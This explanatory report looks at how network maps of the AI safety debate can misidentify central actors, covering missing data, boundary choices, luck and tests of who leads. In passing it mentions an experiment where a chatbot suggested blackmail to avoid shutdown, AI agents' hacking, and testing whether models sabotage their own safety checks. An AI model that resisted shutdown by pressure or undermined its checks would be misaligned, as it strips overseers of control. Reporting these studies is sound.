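### Creators paid to talk about AI

Campaigners can also reach the public by paying people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen online creators, including former climate activists and someone who had posted about books. During the fellowship, they had to devote 60% of their content to AI's impact on society, such as automation at work or the risk of catastrophe.

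This is unusually pure agenda-setting, because the condition fixes the subject but leaves the conclusion to the creator. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly posts about AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70% women. Horizon, by contrast, says it also lets the fellow and the host choose the subject.

ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns about superintelligence, pays for individual videos. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode of the science channel SciShow that it sponsored reached 1.8 million. On a map of who follows whom, ControlAI would look unimportant and might have no tie to SciShow.

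The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar programme and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. Leading the Future spent as much on the midterms as the programme would spend in 45 years at that rate. Leading the Future also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which HR NEWS says can run adverts about political issues without naming its donors. These adverts can reach millions of people who don't follow the network or know who paid for them.

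A creator doesn't necessarily share a sponsor's views. Hank Green, who made the paid post for ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes different points of view seriously. An analyst who treated payment as agreement would wrongly count Green as sharing ControlAI's position.

Even the source of an idea can be hard to identify. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. Anthropic's researchers supplied the story and Spartz found the word that made people click, but a record of payments wouldn't connect them.

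It is also unclear how much these videos change what the public worries about. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of AI. But the Seismic Foundation, which itself works on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible AI concerns, behind job losses and the effect on relationships. Sponsors could measure the videos' effect by releasing them in randomly chosen weeks and tracking what people then post about, as King and colleagues did with news stories.

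## What the data leave out

A payment to a video creator leaves a record that an analyst can map, but a remark in a company meeting usually doesn't. The analyst also has to decide which recorded people and ties to include. Both the missing records and these decisions can change who looks central.

### Who counts as part of the debate

*The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (Laumann, Marsden and Prensky, 1983) discusses the difficulty of deciding who belongs to a network. A person left outside the boundary gets no centrality score, and their ties don't add to anyone else's. Whoever sets the boundary therefore partly decides who will be central.

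*Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2006) describes three ways, taken from earlier work, to draw a network's boundary. An analyst can set a rule, such as including everyone with at least two papers on a topic. The analyst can also include whoever the members recognise as one of them, or pick a setting, such as a forum, and include everyone who interacts there. For AI safety, these would produce three quite different lists. An engineer who tests image classifiers on blurry photos might match a safety keyword without having felt part of the field. A campaigner whom everyone in the field knows might have written no papers.

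Kossinets gives the example of a study that mapped romantic relationships among pupils at an American high school. More than half of the relationships pupils reported were with people who didn't go there, so the map omitted those relationships. The study still attributed the network's shape to a norm among the pupils. A map of AI safety researchers has the same weakness if it leaves out the funders and journalists they deal with.

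All the maps of the AI safety debate depend on choices about what to include. Two doctoral students picked 200 papers by hand, Brooks started from about 50 accounts he already valued, and Kirchner and colleagues saw a fall in arXiv papers that resulted from how they had collected them. Nowell, Velez and colleagues warn in *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains* (2018) that a network's boundaries get harder to draw as the problem gets more complex, and AI safety involves computer science, law, philosophy and campaigning.

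The boundary can even reverse a finding about who leads. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly institutions contributed to 692 papers on bias in AI, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all institutions contribute equally and 1 if one contributes everything. It was 0.59 when they counted all authors and 0.39 when they counted only first authors, whom they treat as leading the work. They concluded that leadership is spread more widely than participation.

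But the first figure covers 703 institutions, and the second covers only the 369 that had a first author. The other 334 took part without leading any paper. If $n$ institutions have a coefficient of $G$, adding others with a share of zero to make $N$ in total changes it to

$$G'=1-\frac{n}{N}(1-G)$$

The coefficient for first authors rises from 0.39 across 369 institutions to 0.68 across 703. So across those 703 institutions, leadership is more concentrated than participation, the opposite of what Shrestha and colleagues concluded.

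### Missing ties and mistaken identities

In the seven-person example, G is the broker because G has worked with both C and D. Suppose G's only work with C was an internal report that the analyst doesn't know about. G's betweenness then falls from 9 to 0. D has the highest score, 2, because G can reach E and F only through D. The analyst would name D as the broker, although D connects G only to E and F, who are in D's own camp.

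The missing C–G tie also cuts A, B and C off from everyone else and makes G look like a fringe member of AI ethics. Homophily now depends on G's label. In the complete network, it was 87.5% whichever camp G belonged to. Without the tie, it is 85.7% if G belongs to AI safety and 100% if G belongs to AI ethics.

Other errors can do as much damage:

| Error | Highest betweenness | G's betweenness |
|---|---|---|
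| None | G (9) | 9 |
| The C–G tie is missing | D (2) | 0 |
| A is missing | D and G (6 each) | 6 |
| C is missing | D (2) | 0 |
| The analyst treats B and E as one person | "B/E" (3.5) | 0.5 |
| The analyst treats G as two people, one tied to C and one to D | C and D (2 each) | 0 |

Treating B and E as one person creates a broker who doesn't exist. This can easily happen when two people share a name. Shrestha and colleagues, for instance, counted authors with identical names as the same person. The risk is particularly high for Chinese researchers, because names written with different characters often have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet.

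Pseudonyms are likely to make one person look like two. If G writes papers with C under a real name and forum posts with D under a pseudonym, the analyst sees two minor figures and misses G's role as a broker between C and D. Identifying the person behind the pseudonym would fix the data but could harm that person. A reasonable compromise is to join two identities only when their owner has publicly linked them, and to report how many pseudonymous accounts remain unlinked.

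In a thesis on networks of company boards, Lucchese tested 15 kinds of data error, including misspelled names, on six networks. Most of the errors changed the networks very little, and the errors barely affected the groups found by community detection. Degree was much less sensitive to the errors than betweenness. This suggests that an analyst can correctly identify the main groups in a debate but still pick the wrong person as the link between them.

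The direction of influence also depends on dates. Suppose C and G worked together only in 2019, and G and D only in 2024. G could then pass C's ideas on to D, but not D's ideas to C. If the analyst gets the order wrong, influence seems to run from AI ethics to AI safety. Publication dates can cause this error, because one team may take three years to publish and another three months. Ordinary betweenness ignores dates and gives G a score of 9 in either case.

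### How quickly rankings go wrong

Researchers usually study missing data by starting with a network they treat as complete, removing some of it, and comparing the recalculated scores with the originals. *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt, 2006) does this with random networks, deleting and adding nodes and ties at random, and finds that accuracy declines smoothly as error grows.

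Accuracy can decline smoothly but steeply as more data go missing. As a rough guide from these simulations, if 5% of the data are missing, about three names in a list of the ten most central people will be wrong. At 10%, only slightly more than half the names will be right. At 25%, most of the list will be people who are fairly central but don't belong in the top ten. Incomplete data may distinguish well-connected people from marginal ones, but they are a poor basis for claiming that someone ranks third instead of twelfth.

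Missing data affect some networks more than others. Smith and Moody (2013) removed people at random from 12 real networks in *Structural effects of network sampling coverage I*. Closeness and in-degree were robust to these removals, but measures of how far betweenness or Bonacich centrality (a relative of eigenvector centrality) is concentrated in a few people were not. Larger and more centralised networks were generally less affected, which is mildly reassuring for maps of thousands of researchers.

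Kossinets's results are less reassuring. He used 22,016 physics papers by 16,726 authors and treated an error of up to 10% as tolerable. The error in the size of the largest connected group exceeded this limit once about 8% of the authors or 15% of the papers were missing. When authors were missing, the group also shrank faster than in a comparable random network. However, he tested properties of whole networks and didn't check whether the same people still ranked highest.

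Missing papers also make a field look more cliquish, because the groups of authors on the remaining papers stay intact but lose some of the links between them. With random teams, an average of $\mu$ papers per author and a share $\theta$ of the papers missing, the expected clustering is

$$C=\frac{1}{1+\mu(1-\theta)}$$

With three papers per author, clustering rises from 0.25 in the full data to 0.40 when half the papers are missing. A short list of important papers could therefore make AI safety look like a set of closed groups even if its researchers work with many different people.

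### Why it matters who is missing

In most of these simulations, everyone is equally likely to be missing. Shvydun (2025), in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, objects that this isn't true of many real networks. Criminals, for example, deliberately hide some of their contacts. Shvydun tested 16 centrality measures on 113 networks and found that some of the measures were highly vulnerable to incomplete data. But most of those networks have fewer than 100 nodes, and about 44% connect characters in films, so the results may not apply to a large research field.

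Leaving a central person out of the data distorts the network more than leaving out someone at random, partly because more ties disappear with them. In Kossinets's physics data, the average author had 5.69 co-authors, so omitting an author at random removes about six ties on average. If an author's chance of being missing is proportional to their number of co-authors, the average loss is about 13 ties.

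The position of the lost ties matters too. In the seven-person example, losing A leaves G level with D at the top, but losing C reduces G's score to zero because C was G's only link to the rest of the camp. With eigenvector centrality, losing a prominent person also makes everyone they worked with look less important. *Network sampling coverage II* (Smith, Moody and Morgan, 2017) found that Bonacich centrality is highly sensitive to the loss of central nodes.

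Hsieh, Ko and colleagues (2018) add in *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks* that the direction and size of the errors depend on which groups are more likely to be missing. In AI safety, these probably include people who work inside companies, write under pseudonyms or publish in Chinese. Several of them could be central, and simulating data missing at random would not show how their absence affects the ranking.

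### The cost of data from X

Jess and Bayhan collected their posts about ChatGPT through free academic access, which X has since abolished. They say researchers now need a developer account and a paid level of access, and that the right level depends on their budget, how many posts they need and when people wrote them. Researchers can also copy data from web pages, which is slower and more complicated, or look for an existing dataset, but few are available and they raise privacy concerns.

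The cost of collecting posts can affect who looks central, because a team that can afford only a few thousand has a reason to use narrow search terms or a short list of starting accounts. The cost also makes it harder for a second team to repeat the study with different choices.

Jess and Bayhan point out that their tools work with any platform that provides the text, date and interactions for each post. An analyst could therefore switch to a site with free data, but its users may be quite different from those on X. Laumann and colleagues warned that analysts may miss important ties by using "data that are merely convenient".

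### Company documents and private conversations

Some AI safety research appears only as a preprint, a blog post or a system card, a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. *Mind the Gap!* left out preprints. A system card often lists the company as its author, so an analyst can add it to a map of organisations but may not know whom to credit on a map of people. The employee who devised an important test could be missing from the map of people even if other companies copied it.

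ETO's Map of Science includes preprints but no unpublished research, and ETO says it can't know how much unpublished research exists. It advises against using the map to study trade secrets or commercially sensitive work. It also recommends caution with data from the last one or two years, because the sources take time to add new publications. That is a long delay for a debate where an open letter can introduce a new question within a week.

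Private conversations are even harder to study. Suppose an employee suggests in a company chat that someone should test whether models can sabotage their own safety checks. Three colleagues run the test and publish a paper that thanks the employee in its acknowledgements. A co-authorship map would include only the three colleagues. The acknowledgements would indicate that the employee helped, but not whether they proposed the idea or proofread the draft.

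Interviews can recover some of these ties, even when important people refuse to take part. Kossinets illustrates this with another network of seven people. Leaving one person out altogether lowers the average number of ties by about 25%. If three people are in the network but don't answer the survey, the average falls by less than 15%, because others still report working with them. An analyst could ask AI safety researchers who persuaded them to take up their current question. If ten of them named an executive who never gives interviews, that executive could still appear on the map. Memories are unreliable and some employees can't discuss their work, but this method would find people who don't appear in publication data.

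### Research outside the English-speaking world

The study by Shrestha and colleagues also covers geography, though its subject is bias research, which is closer to AI ethics than to AI safety. Authors in the United States led 337 of the 692 papers (48.7%), followed by China with 51, the United Kingdom with 47 and Germany with 39. India had 20. The Gini coefficient across the 52 contributing countries was 0.78. Including countries with no papers, for a total of 195, would raise it to about 0.94.

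Shrestha and colleagues argue that the concentration matters most in research on general methods for defining and reducing unfairness, because specialists in fields such as medicine then use its definitions and tests. US authors led 58.3% of those papers, so researchers in one country would have a large influence on what others count as bias. This is plausible, since general fairness papers were the most cited, but the study didn't trace which definitions later papers adopted.

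The search method may account for some of the concentration. Shrestha and colleagues used English keywords and databases that mainly cover English-language work from richer countries. They then followed citations from the papers they found, which would tend to lead to more of the same literature. They accept that they can't separate gaps in the databases from real differences in output, but think better coverage is unlikely to reverse the imbalance. For most countries they are probably right. China has 51 papers in the data and would need 286 more to match the United States. That is a large gap, but the search covered too little Chinese-language work to rule out that many missing papers.

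ETO's map similarly leaves out publications available only in journals based in China. Someone whose Chinese articles influence what laboratories in Beijing test might appear on it only as the fourth author of one English paper. That person might well be marginal to the debate in English, but an analyst would be wrong to call them marginal to AI safety. Researchers working in different languages may have different agendas, and translating the missing papers wouldn't by itself show whether people in one debate read work from the other.

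### Which records contain which people

| Actor | Papers and citations | Forums and X | Letters and hearings | Records of grants, lobbying and donations | What these sources tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory executive | Sometimes, often among many authors | If they post | Often | As a donor or through company lobbying | Decisions about what staff may study or publish |
| Academic | Usually | Sometimes | Often | As a grant recipient | Advice to students and anonymous reviews |
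| Forum writer | Rarely | Usually, perhaps under a pseudonym | Sometimes | Sometimes, as a grant recipient | Private drafts and group chats |
| Funder | In acknowledgements | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Applications it rejected or discouraged |
| Civil servant | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, as a witness | Rarely, except on a funded placement | Memos, meetings and draft laws |
| Journalist | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Conversations with sources and editors |

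These tendencies have many exceptions, but a ranking based on papers will favour academics even if funders have more influence over which questions people study, and a ranking based on X may leave out the civil servant who wrote the law people there are debating. The obvious source of data on journalists is an archive of news stories, but none of the maps of the AI safety debate uses one to build its ties.

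Combining all the sources in one network doesn't fully solve the problem, because the analyst would have to decide how many citations should count as much as one grant, or whether following someone on X should count as much as testifying at the same hearing as them. It is usually clearer to draw a separate network for each kind of tie and report where a person ranks in each.

### Checks that a careful study can run

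Analysts can repeat a study with several collections of data, such as conference papers, preprints and forum posts, and see who ranks highly in all of them. If two collections are independent, their overlap also gives an estimate of how many people are missing. Suppose one contains 400 authors, the other contains 300, and 120 are in both. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000, but the two collections contain only 580 different people, so about 420 are missing. In practice, well-known people are more likely to be in both collections, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out people who would never appear in either collection, such as most civil servants.

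Random deletion shows how easily a ranking changes. An analyst could remove a random 10% of the people a thousand times and report how often each member of the top ten stays there. In the seven-person network, the analyst can check every case of a single missing tie. G remains the sole leader in four of the eight cases and shares the lead in two, but G's score falls to zero in the other two. The analyst should therefore report that G is probably the broker but that the result depends on two ties. Because real gaps aren't random, the analyst should also remove whole groups, such as everyone at one company, and see who takes their place.

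This test starts from data that are already incomplete, so it can't show how including people outside the boundary would change the results. To find out, the analyst has to move the boundary, for example by requiring one paper instead of two, dropping a disputed keyword, or adding everyone who has worked with somebody already in the network. Kossinets recommends a similar expansion for studies of organisations, following ties to the outside and checking whether the main measures change. If adding 200 people barely affects the top ten, readers can have more confidence in that ranking.

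Publishing the list of nodes would also help. The list should show which people the analyst considered but left out, why each was excluded, and which names were merged. Researchers who know the field could then point out that an influential person is missing or that two entries refer to the same person.

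## Attention, and whether central actors lead or follow

Even a map that included everyone would not show why some people are central. Some attract attention because they raise questions that other people take up. Others attract it because they were already well known or had just written about something when it became news.

### How attention accumulates

Newcomers to a debate tend to follow, cite and work with people who are already prominent, partly because those are the names they have heard. Network researchers call the simplest model of this preferential attachment. The chance that a new tie goes to a node is proportional to the number of ties the node already has:

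$$P(i)=\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

Here $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$. In the seven-person network, the degrees add up to 16. If an eighth person joins and works with one of the others, they pick C with probability 3/16 (18.8%) and A with probability 2/16 (12.5%). If they pick C, the next newcomer picks C with probability 4/18 (22.2%), while D's chance falls from 18.8% to 16.7%. Being the broker doesn't raise G's chance of being picked, because the probabilities depend only on how many ties each person has.

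Under this rule, small early differences can grow very large. Suppose two equally good writers have one follower each, and 98 newcomers arrive one at a time. Each newcomer follows one of the two, with probability proportional to how many followers that writer already has. Every final split, from 1–99 to 99–1, is equally likely. The writer who gains the first newcomer finishes ahead about 75% of the time. About half the time, one writer ends up with at least 75 of the 100 followers. If the newcomers chose by coin toss instead, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a million tries.

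Preferential attachment can produce hubs in a network even if nobody in it is any better than anyone else. Differences in quality would also make attention unequal, so the hubs in a real network don't show that luck created them. Preferential attachment is still a good reason not to treat centrality as a sign of merit. But a writer who gained followers by luck may have plenty of influence over what others discuss, because those followers read what they write next.

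### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

An analyst can't rerun history to check whether different early luck would have produced different hubs. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by running the same artificial market eight times.

The experimenters recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else was randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. The experimenters measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without download counts, where people chose independently.

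The team ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top. Both times, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group, and the ranked list increased the inequality.

The songs' success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this by taking a song's share of all downloads in each world and averaging the differences between every pair of worlds. For example, a song with 2%, 4% and 9% of downloads in three worlds has differences of 2, 5 and 7 percentage points, or about 4.7 on average. These differences were larger when people could see download counts, and larger still when they saw the ranked list.

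Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A later version of the experiment with 2,930 participants, who differed considerably in background and taste, gave similar results.

A forum that puts highly rated posts at the top works much like the ranked list. An excellent post on AI risk would probably find some readers in any world. But if five good posts address the same question, which one becomes the standard reference may depend heavily on who happened to vote in the first hour. Salganik and colleagues add that success tends to look predictable in retrospect, which is a reason to be wary of explanations of why a particular researcher was bound to become central.

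They expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media coverage also play a part. However, researchers can test some of each other's claims, such as whether a method fools an image classifier, which music fans can't do. Quality may therefore count for more in technical work than in music, while early luck may matter more for speculative questions, such as what a superintelligent system would want.

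### Followers and retweets

Being popular on social media may not even make a user's posts spread. In *Measuring User Influence in Twitter*, Cha, Haddadi and colleagues (2010) collected nearly 55 million accounts, 2 billion follows and 1.7 billion tweets. They compared only the 6.2 million users with at least ten tweets and a valid screen name, ranking them by followers, by retweets received and by mentions received.

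The table gives the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last two columns cover only the users with the most followers.

| Rankings compared | All users | Top 10% by followers | Top 1% by followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers and retweets | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Followers and mentions | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Retweets and mentions | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

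Cha and colleagues think the correlations for all users are fairly high mainly because millions of people tie at the bottom of all three rankings. Among popular users, follower rank is only weakly related to retweets. Only two people, Ashton Kutcher and Puff Daddy, were in the top 20 on all three lists. The most followed accounts included politicians, athletes and actors, while the most retweeted included news sites and services that collect links.

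Selecting people by their follower counts would itself lower the correlations somewhat, because it leaves less variation in followers to compare. But the team got similar results when they selected the top users by retweets or mentions, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. A bigger limitation is that they counted total retweets, so someone who posts constantly can rank above someone who posts rarely but whose posts are widely shared. When they divided retweets by the number of tweets, local opinion leaders ranked highest instead.

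The data are from 2009 and cover all of Twitter. Brooks's ranking of AI commentators may predict spread better than raw follower counts, because it covers a specialist circle without the biggest celebrities. An analyst could check this by comparing each account's rank with how many other people in the network later took up the subjects of its posts.

### Whether it matters who starts

In 2007, Watts and Dodds used computer simulations, summarised by Cha and colleagues, to challenge the popular theory that a few unusually persuasive, well-connected people drive trends and that winning them over wins over everyone else. In the simulations, a person adopts an innovation once enough others have done so, and the "influentials" are the 10% with the most influence. Influentials set off more and larger cascades than average people, but large cascades could start without them, and starting with one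 didn't guarantee success. When the people in a network were much alike, influentials did no better than anyone else. Watts concluded that a trend depends more on how ready a society is for it than on who starts it, and he called the people who start trends "accidental" influentials.

The seven-person network shows how this can happen. Suppose people start discussing a question once a certain share of their contacts are discussing it. The table gives the number of people who end up discussing it, including the person who started it.

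| Share of contacts needed | A, B, E or F starts | C or D starts | G starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| One half | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If people join a discussion once a third of their contacts are in it, anyone can start one that reaches everyone, but if they wait for two thirds, nobody can. A, who is marginal, does as well as C in every row. G, who has the highest betweenness, does worst when the threshold is half, because G's contacts C and D each have two other contacts who aren't yet discussing the question.

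This is only a simulation, and its results depend on the rule for how people adopt an idea. A rule that requires several contacts makes sense for changing one's research field, which is risky to do alone. But one striking post can be enough to get someone arguing about a question, which gives a person with a huge audience a clear advantage. Influentials also still have a larger effect on average in the original result. That result counts against the idea that they are indispensable, and so against assuming that a question became popular because a central person raised it.

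### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how quickly someone can become central. His post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" had drawn over 110 million views that week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. An analyst mapping the debate in August would have had little reason to single him out from the other signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, and preferential attachment would have given him few of the new ties.

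Cha and colleagues concluded that people gain influence on Twitter through sustained effort, such as posting about a single topic, and not by accident. Coxon's case fits Watts's view better, because far more famous people had already given the same message. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–20%, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei had said the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

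The warning may have spread this time for several reasons. Coxon had given up his job, which makes a warning more credible. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' hacking two months earlier, and Americans were already unhappy with AI. Axios also says the post became much more explosive when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed it and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. If Hubinger's support was decisive, the warning's spread did depend on a well-placed insider.

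One case isn't enough to separate these explanations, but comparing similar resignations would help. If someone in a similar job had resigned with the same warning in 2024 and hardly anyone had noticed, timing or luck would be a better explanation than the person's position.

It also matters whose agenda one means. Coxon didn't put extinction on the agenda of AI safety researchers, who had been discussing it for years, but the number of other people discussing it grew. Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for other senators the following week, though he had also proposed a ban on superintelligence and might have held the briefing anyway.

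The choice of dates then largely determines what a map shows. Coxon would be marginal in data that end in August and perhaps the most prominent person in data from the second week of September. Sam Altman's sudden jump in Jess and Bayhan's data is a smaller example. An analyst could find out whether Coxon remains influential by checking months later whether others take up new questions he raises.

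### How the debate moved after ChatGPT

Sometimes a debate changes direction without an obvious leader. Researchers examined 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They found two main ways of discussing risk. One was abstract and philosophical, about what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do. The other dealt with tangible dangers, such as criminals using existing language models to write malware.

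The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of post and had a program measure how similar each post was to them. On 40 posts that people had also labelled, the program matched the people's joint label 85% of the time. The share of posts it classified as tangible rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% afterwards. A smaller change in the same direction followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the posts that the program classified with the highest confidence.

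Here the authors seem to have followed an agenda set by an event. But some of the shift could come from the method, because at least one of the model sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT. Only posts written after ChatGPT's release could use the name, and using it would tend to make a post look more tangible, even if its argument dated from 2021. Repeating the analysis with every product name replaced by "the chatbot" would show how much this matters.

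The comparison doesn't show whether people changed their minds either. Most authors wrote posts of both kinds if one counts every classification, so the forum hadn't split into two camps. But newcomers attracted by ChatGPT could have written many of the tangible posts while existing members posted as before. Tracking only people who posted in both years would distinguish an influx of newcomers from a change of mind.

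Swedish newspapers changed in a similar way. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched their opinion pages from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. The number of articles grew quickly after ChatGPT's release, and the number about short-term risks grew much faster than the number about long-term or existential ones.

Swedish opinion writers and LessWrong authors probably read different things, so a shared reaction to ChatGPT is a more natural explanation than one group leading the other. In a sense, that makes OpenAI the agenda-setter, because it changed what both groups wrote about by releasing a product. A product release wouldn't appear as a tie on any of the maps.

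### Who led the debate in Sweden

Bruinsma and colleagues also asked who was leading the Swedish debate. They expected it to be academics and people in industry rather than politicians. They sorted the articles by who wrote them and what kind of risk the articles discussed.

| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Companies | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 (as reported) |
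| Companies and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 (as reported) |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 (as reported) |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 (as reported) |

Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, more than twice as many as politicians, and they wrote most of the articles on long-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues take this as support for the view that academics are steering the debate. The rows for everyone except academics don't quite add up to the reported totals, but the differences are small.

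Writing the most articles doesn't show that someone leads the debate. The study has no data on ties between people, so it doesn't measure anyone's position in a network, and it doesn't test whether academics raised topics before others did. Editors also decide which opinion pieces appear, and may prefer a professor on a technical subject. Politicians can raise AI in parliament instead of writing opinion pieces.

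A few people can also dominate such a small collection. One mathematician wrote four of the articles on long-term risk, more than a third of the total, so the "academics" category partly reflects one person's writing. None of the computer scientists' articles focused on long-term risk.

### Testing who goes first

To show that someone leads, an analyst needs evidence that their topics appear before other people take them up and help predict what those people discuss next. The prediction also has to hold after allowing for news that everyone saw. A simple version is a lagged regression, which uses yesterday's figures to predict today's:

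$$y_t=a+b\,y_{t-1}+c\,x_{t-1}+d\,n_{t-1}+e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the share of other people's posts that are about a topic on day $t$, $x_{t-1}$ is the same share for the possible leader's posts the day before, $n_{t-1}$ is the amount of news about the topic that day, and $e_t$ is the unexplained remainder. The term with $y_{t-1}$ accounts for topics that people were already discussing. If $c$ is clearly above zero, the possible leader's posts help predict what others discuss next. The analyst then swaps $x$ and $y$ to see whether other people's posts predict the possible leader's equally well.

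Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used a larger version of this method to test whether members of the US Congress lead or follow the public. They collected 651,116 tweets by members from 2013 and 2014, along with tweets from random US users, people who followed major news outlets, supporters of each party, and 36 large media organisations. A program sorted the words into 100 topics, from which the team derived 46 political issues.

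Members of Congress and their supporters discussed similar issues. The correlation was 0.77 for Republicans and 0.69 for Democrats, compared with 0.34 and 0.38 for the general public. But these figures don't show who went first, so the team used one equation per group:

$$Z_{i,j,t}=\alpha_j+\sum_k\sum_{p=1}^{7}\beta_{k,p}\,Z_{k,j,t-p}+\varepsilon_{i,j,t}$$

$Z_{i,j,t}$ is group $i$'s attention to issue $j$ on day $t$. The equation predicts it from every group's attention on each of the previous seven days, including group $i$'s own. The term $\alpha_j$ allows some issues to get more attention than others all the time, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained part. (Attention enters as log odds, $\ln(Y/(1-Y))$, where $Y$ is the share of the group's discussion, because most shares are close to zero.)

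They then calculated what would follow if one group's attention to an issue rose from 0% to 10% for a single day. After such a rise among Republican supporters, both parties in Congress would give the issue about 3 percentage points more attention in total over the next 15 days. After the same rise among members of Congress, Republican supporters would give it only 0.75 points more if the members were Democrats and 1.25 if they were Republicans. Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators are more likely to follow than to lead, even after controlling for the media. Legislators also respond more to their own supporters than to the general public.

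Equal rises in attention aren't fully comparable across groups, because politicians talk about politics much more than other people do. Legislators devote an extra 10% of a day's discussion to one issue much more often than ordinary users do. The program also learned its topics from Congress's tweets, so it could have missed issues that the public cared about and Congress ignored, which would make Congress look more responsive. Results were similar when the program also learned from everyone else's tweets.

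Barberá and colleagues describe their results as descriptive, since the method can't rule out causes they didn't measure.

### Applying the test to AI

The same design could compare groups in the AI debate, such as company researchers, academics, forum writers and journalists. It would be much harder to apply to individuals. With Brooks's 740 accounts and seven days of history, each equation would have 5,180 coefficients, and most people post about a given topic on only a few days a year. An analyst could instead test a few suspected leaders, one at a time, against everyone else.

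The lags would have to fit the medium. A week is long enough for someone to reply on X, but a researcher who takes up a new question may need a year to publish anything about it. Private conversations can also make a follower look like a leader, as when a researcher describes an idea to a colleague who then posts about it first.

Controlling for news in the equation may not separate the company's influence from a shared reaction to events. Suppose a company always posts about an event one day after it happens and academics always post about it two days after. The company's posts then predict the academics' posts perfectly, even if no academic ever reads them. If the equation includes only yesterday's news, it attributes the academics' posts entirely to the company. Adding the news from two days ago doesn't solve the problem, because that news always coincides with the company's posts from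 yesterday and the regression can't separate their effects. The analyst would need occasions when the company raised a topic without any news, or ignored news that others discussed.

Controlling for news can also hide real leadership. Many people heard of Coxon's warning through journalists. Holding the amount of news coverage fixed would remove this part of his influence from the estimate and might make his influence look small. Controlling for events he didn't cause, such as model releases and security breaches, would be better than controlling for all news about AI.

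### Similar people or influential people

Homophily is a further difficulty. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes it from the problem of shared surroundings, such as exposure to the same news, and describes both as nearly ubiquitous in research on how behaviour spreads through networks.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that an analyst generally can't separate influence from homophily when the similarity comes from a trait the data don't record. Suppose researchers who privately worry about AI takeover tend to follow each other and also tend to write about takeover. If Joan follows Karl and Karl writes about takeover, Karl probably worries about it. Because Joan chose to follow him, she probably does too, and is therefore likely to write about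 takeover next month. Karl's posts predict Joan's even though he had no effect on her.

This false influence can be large. Suppose half of all researchers are worriers. Each month, a worrier writes about takeover with probability 80% and anyone else with probability 20%, whatever other people do. If 90% of follows are between people of the same type, Joan writes about takeover 64% of the time after a month when Karl did, and 36% of the time after a month when he didn't.

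Controlling for Joan's own earlier posts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. She writes about takeover again this month 75% of the time if both she and Karl wrote about it last month, and 55% of the time if only she did. Her own post is imperfect evidence that she is a worrier, so Karl's post still adds some information about whether she is one.

The proof covers this situation in general. In its notation, $X$ is the unrecorded trait, $A_{ij}$ is the tie, and $Y$ is what people do:

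$$Y_j(t-1)\leftarrow X_j\rightarrow A_{ij}\leftarrow X_i\rightarrow Y_i(t)$$

Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Karl's trait and Joan's trait both affect whether she follows him. Among pairs with a tie, the two traits are therefore statistically related, and so are Karl's past posts and Joan's later ones. Recording more data helps only if the data capture everything about the trait that affects either the ties or the posts.

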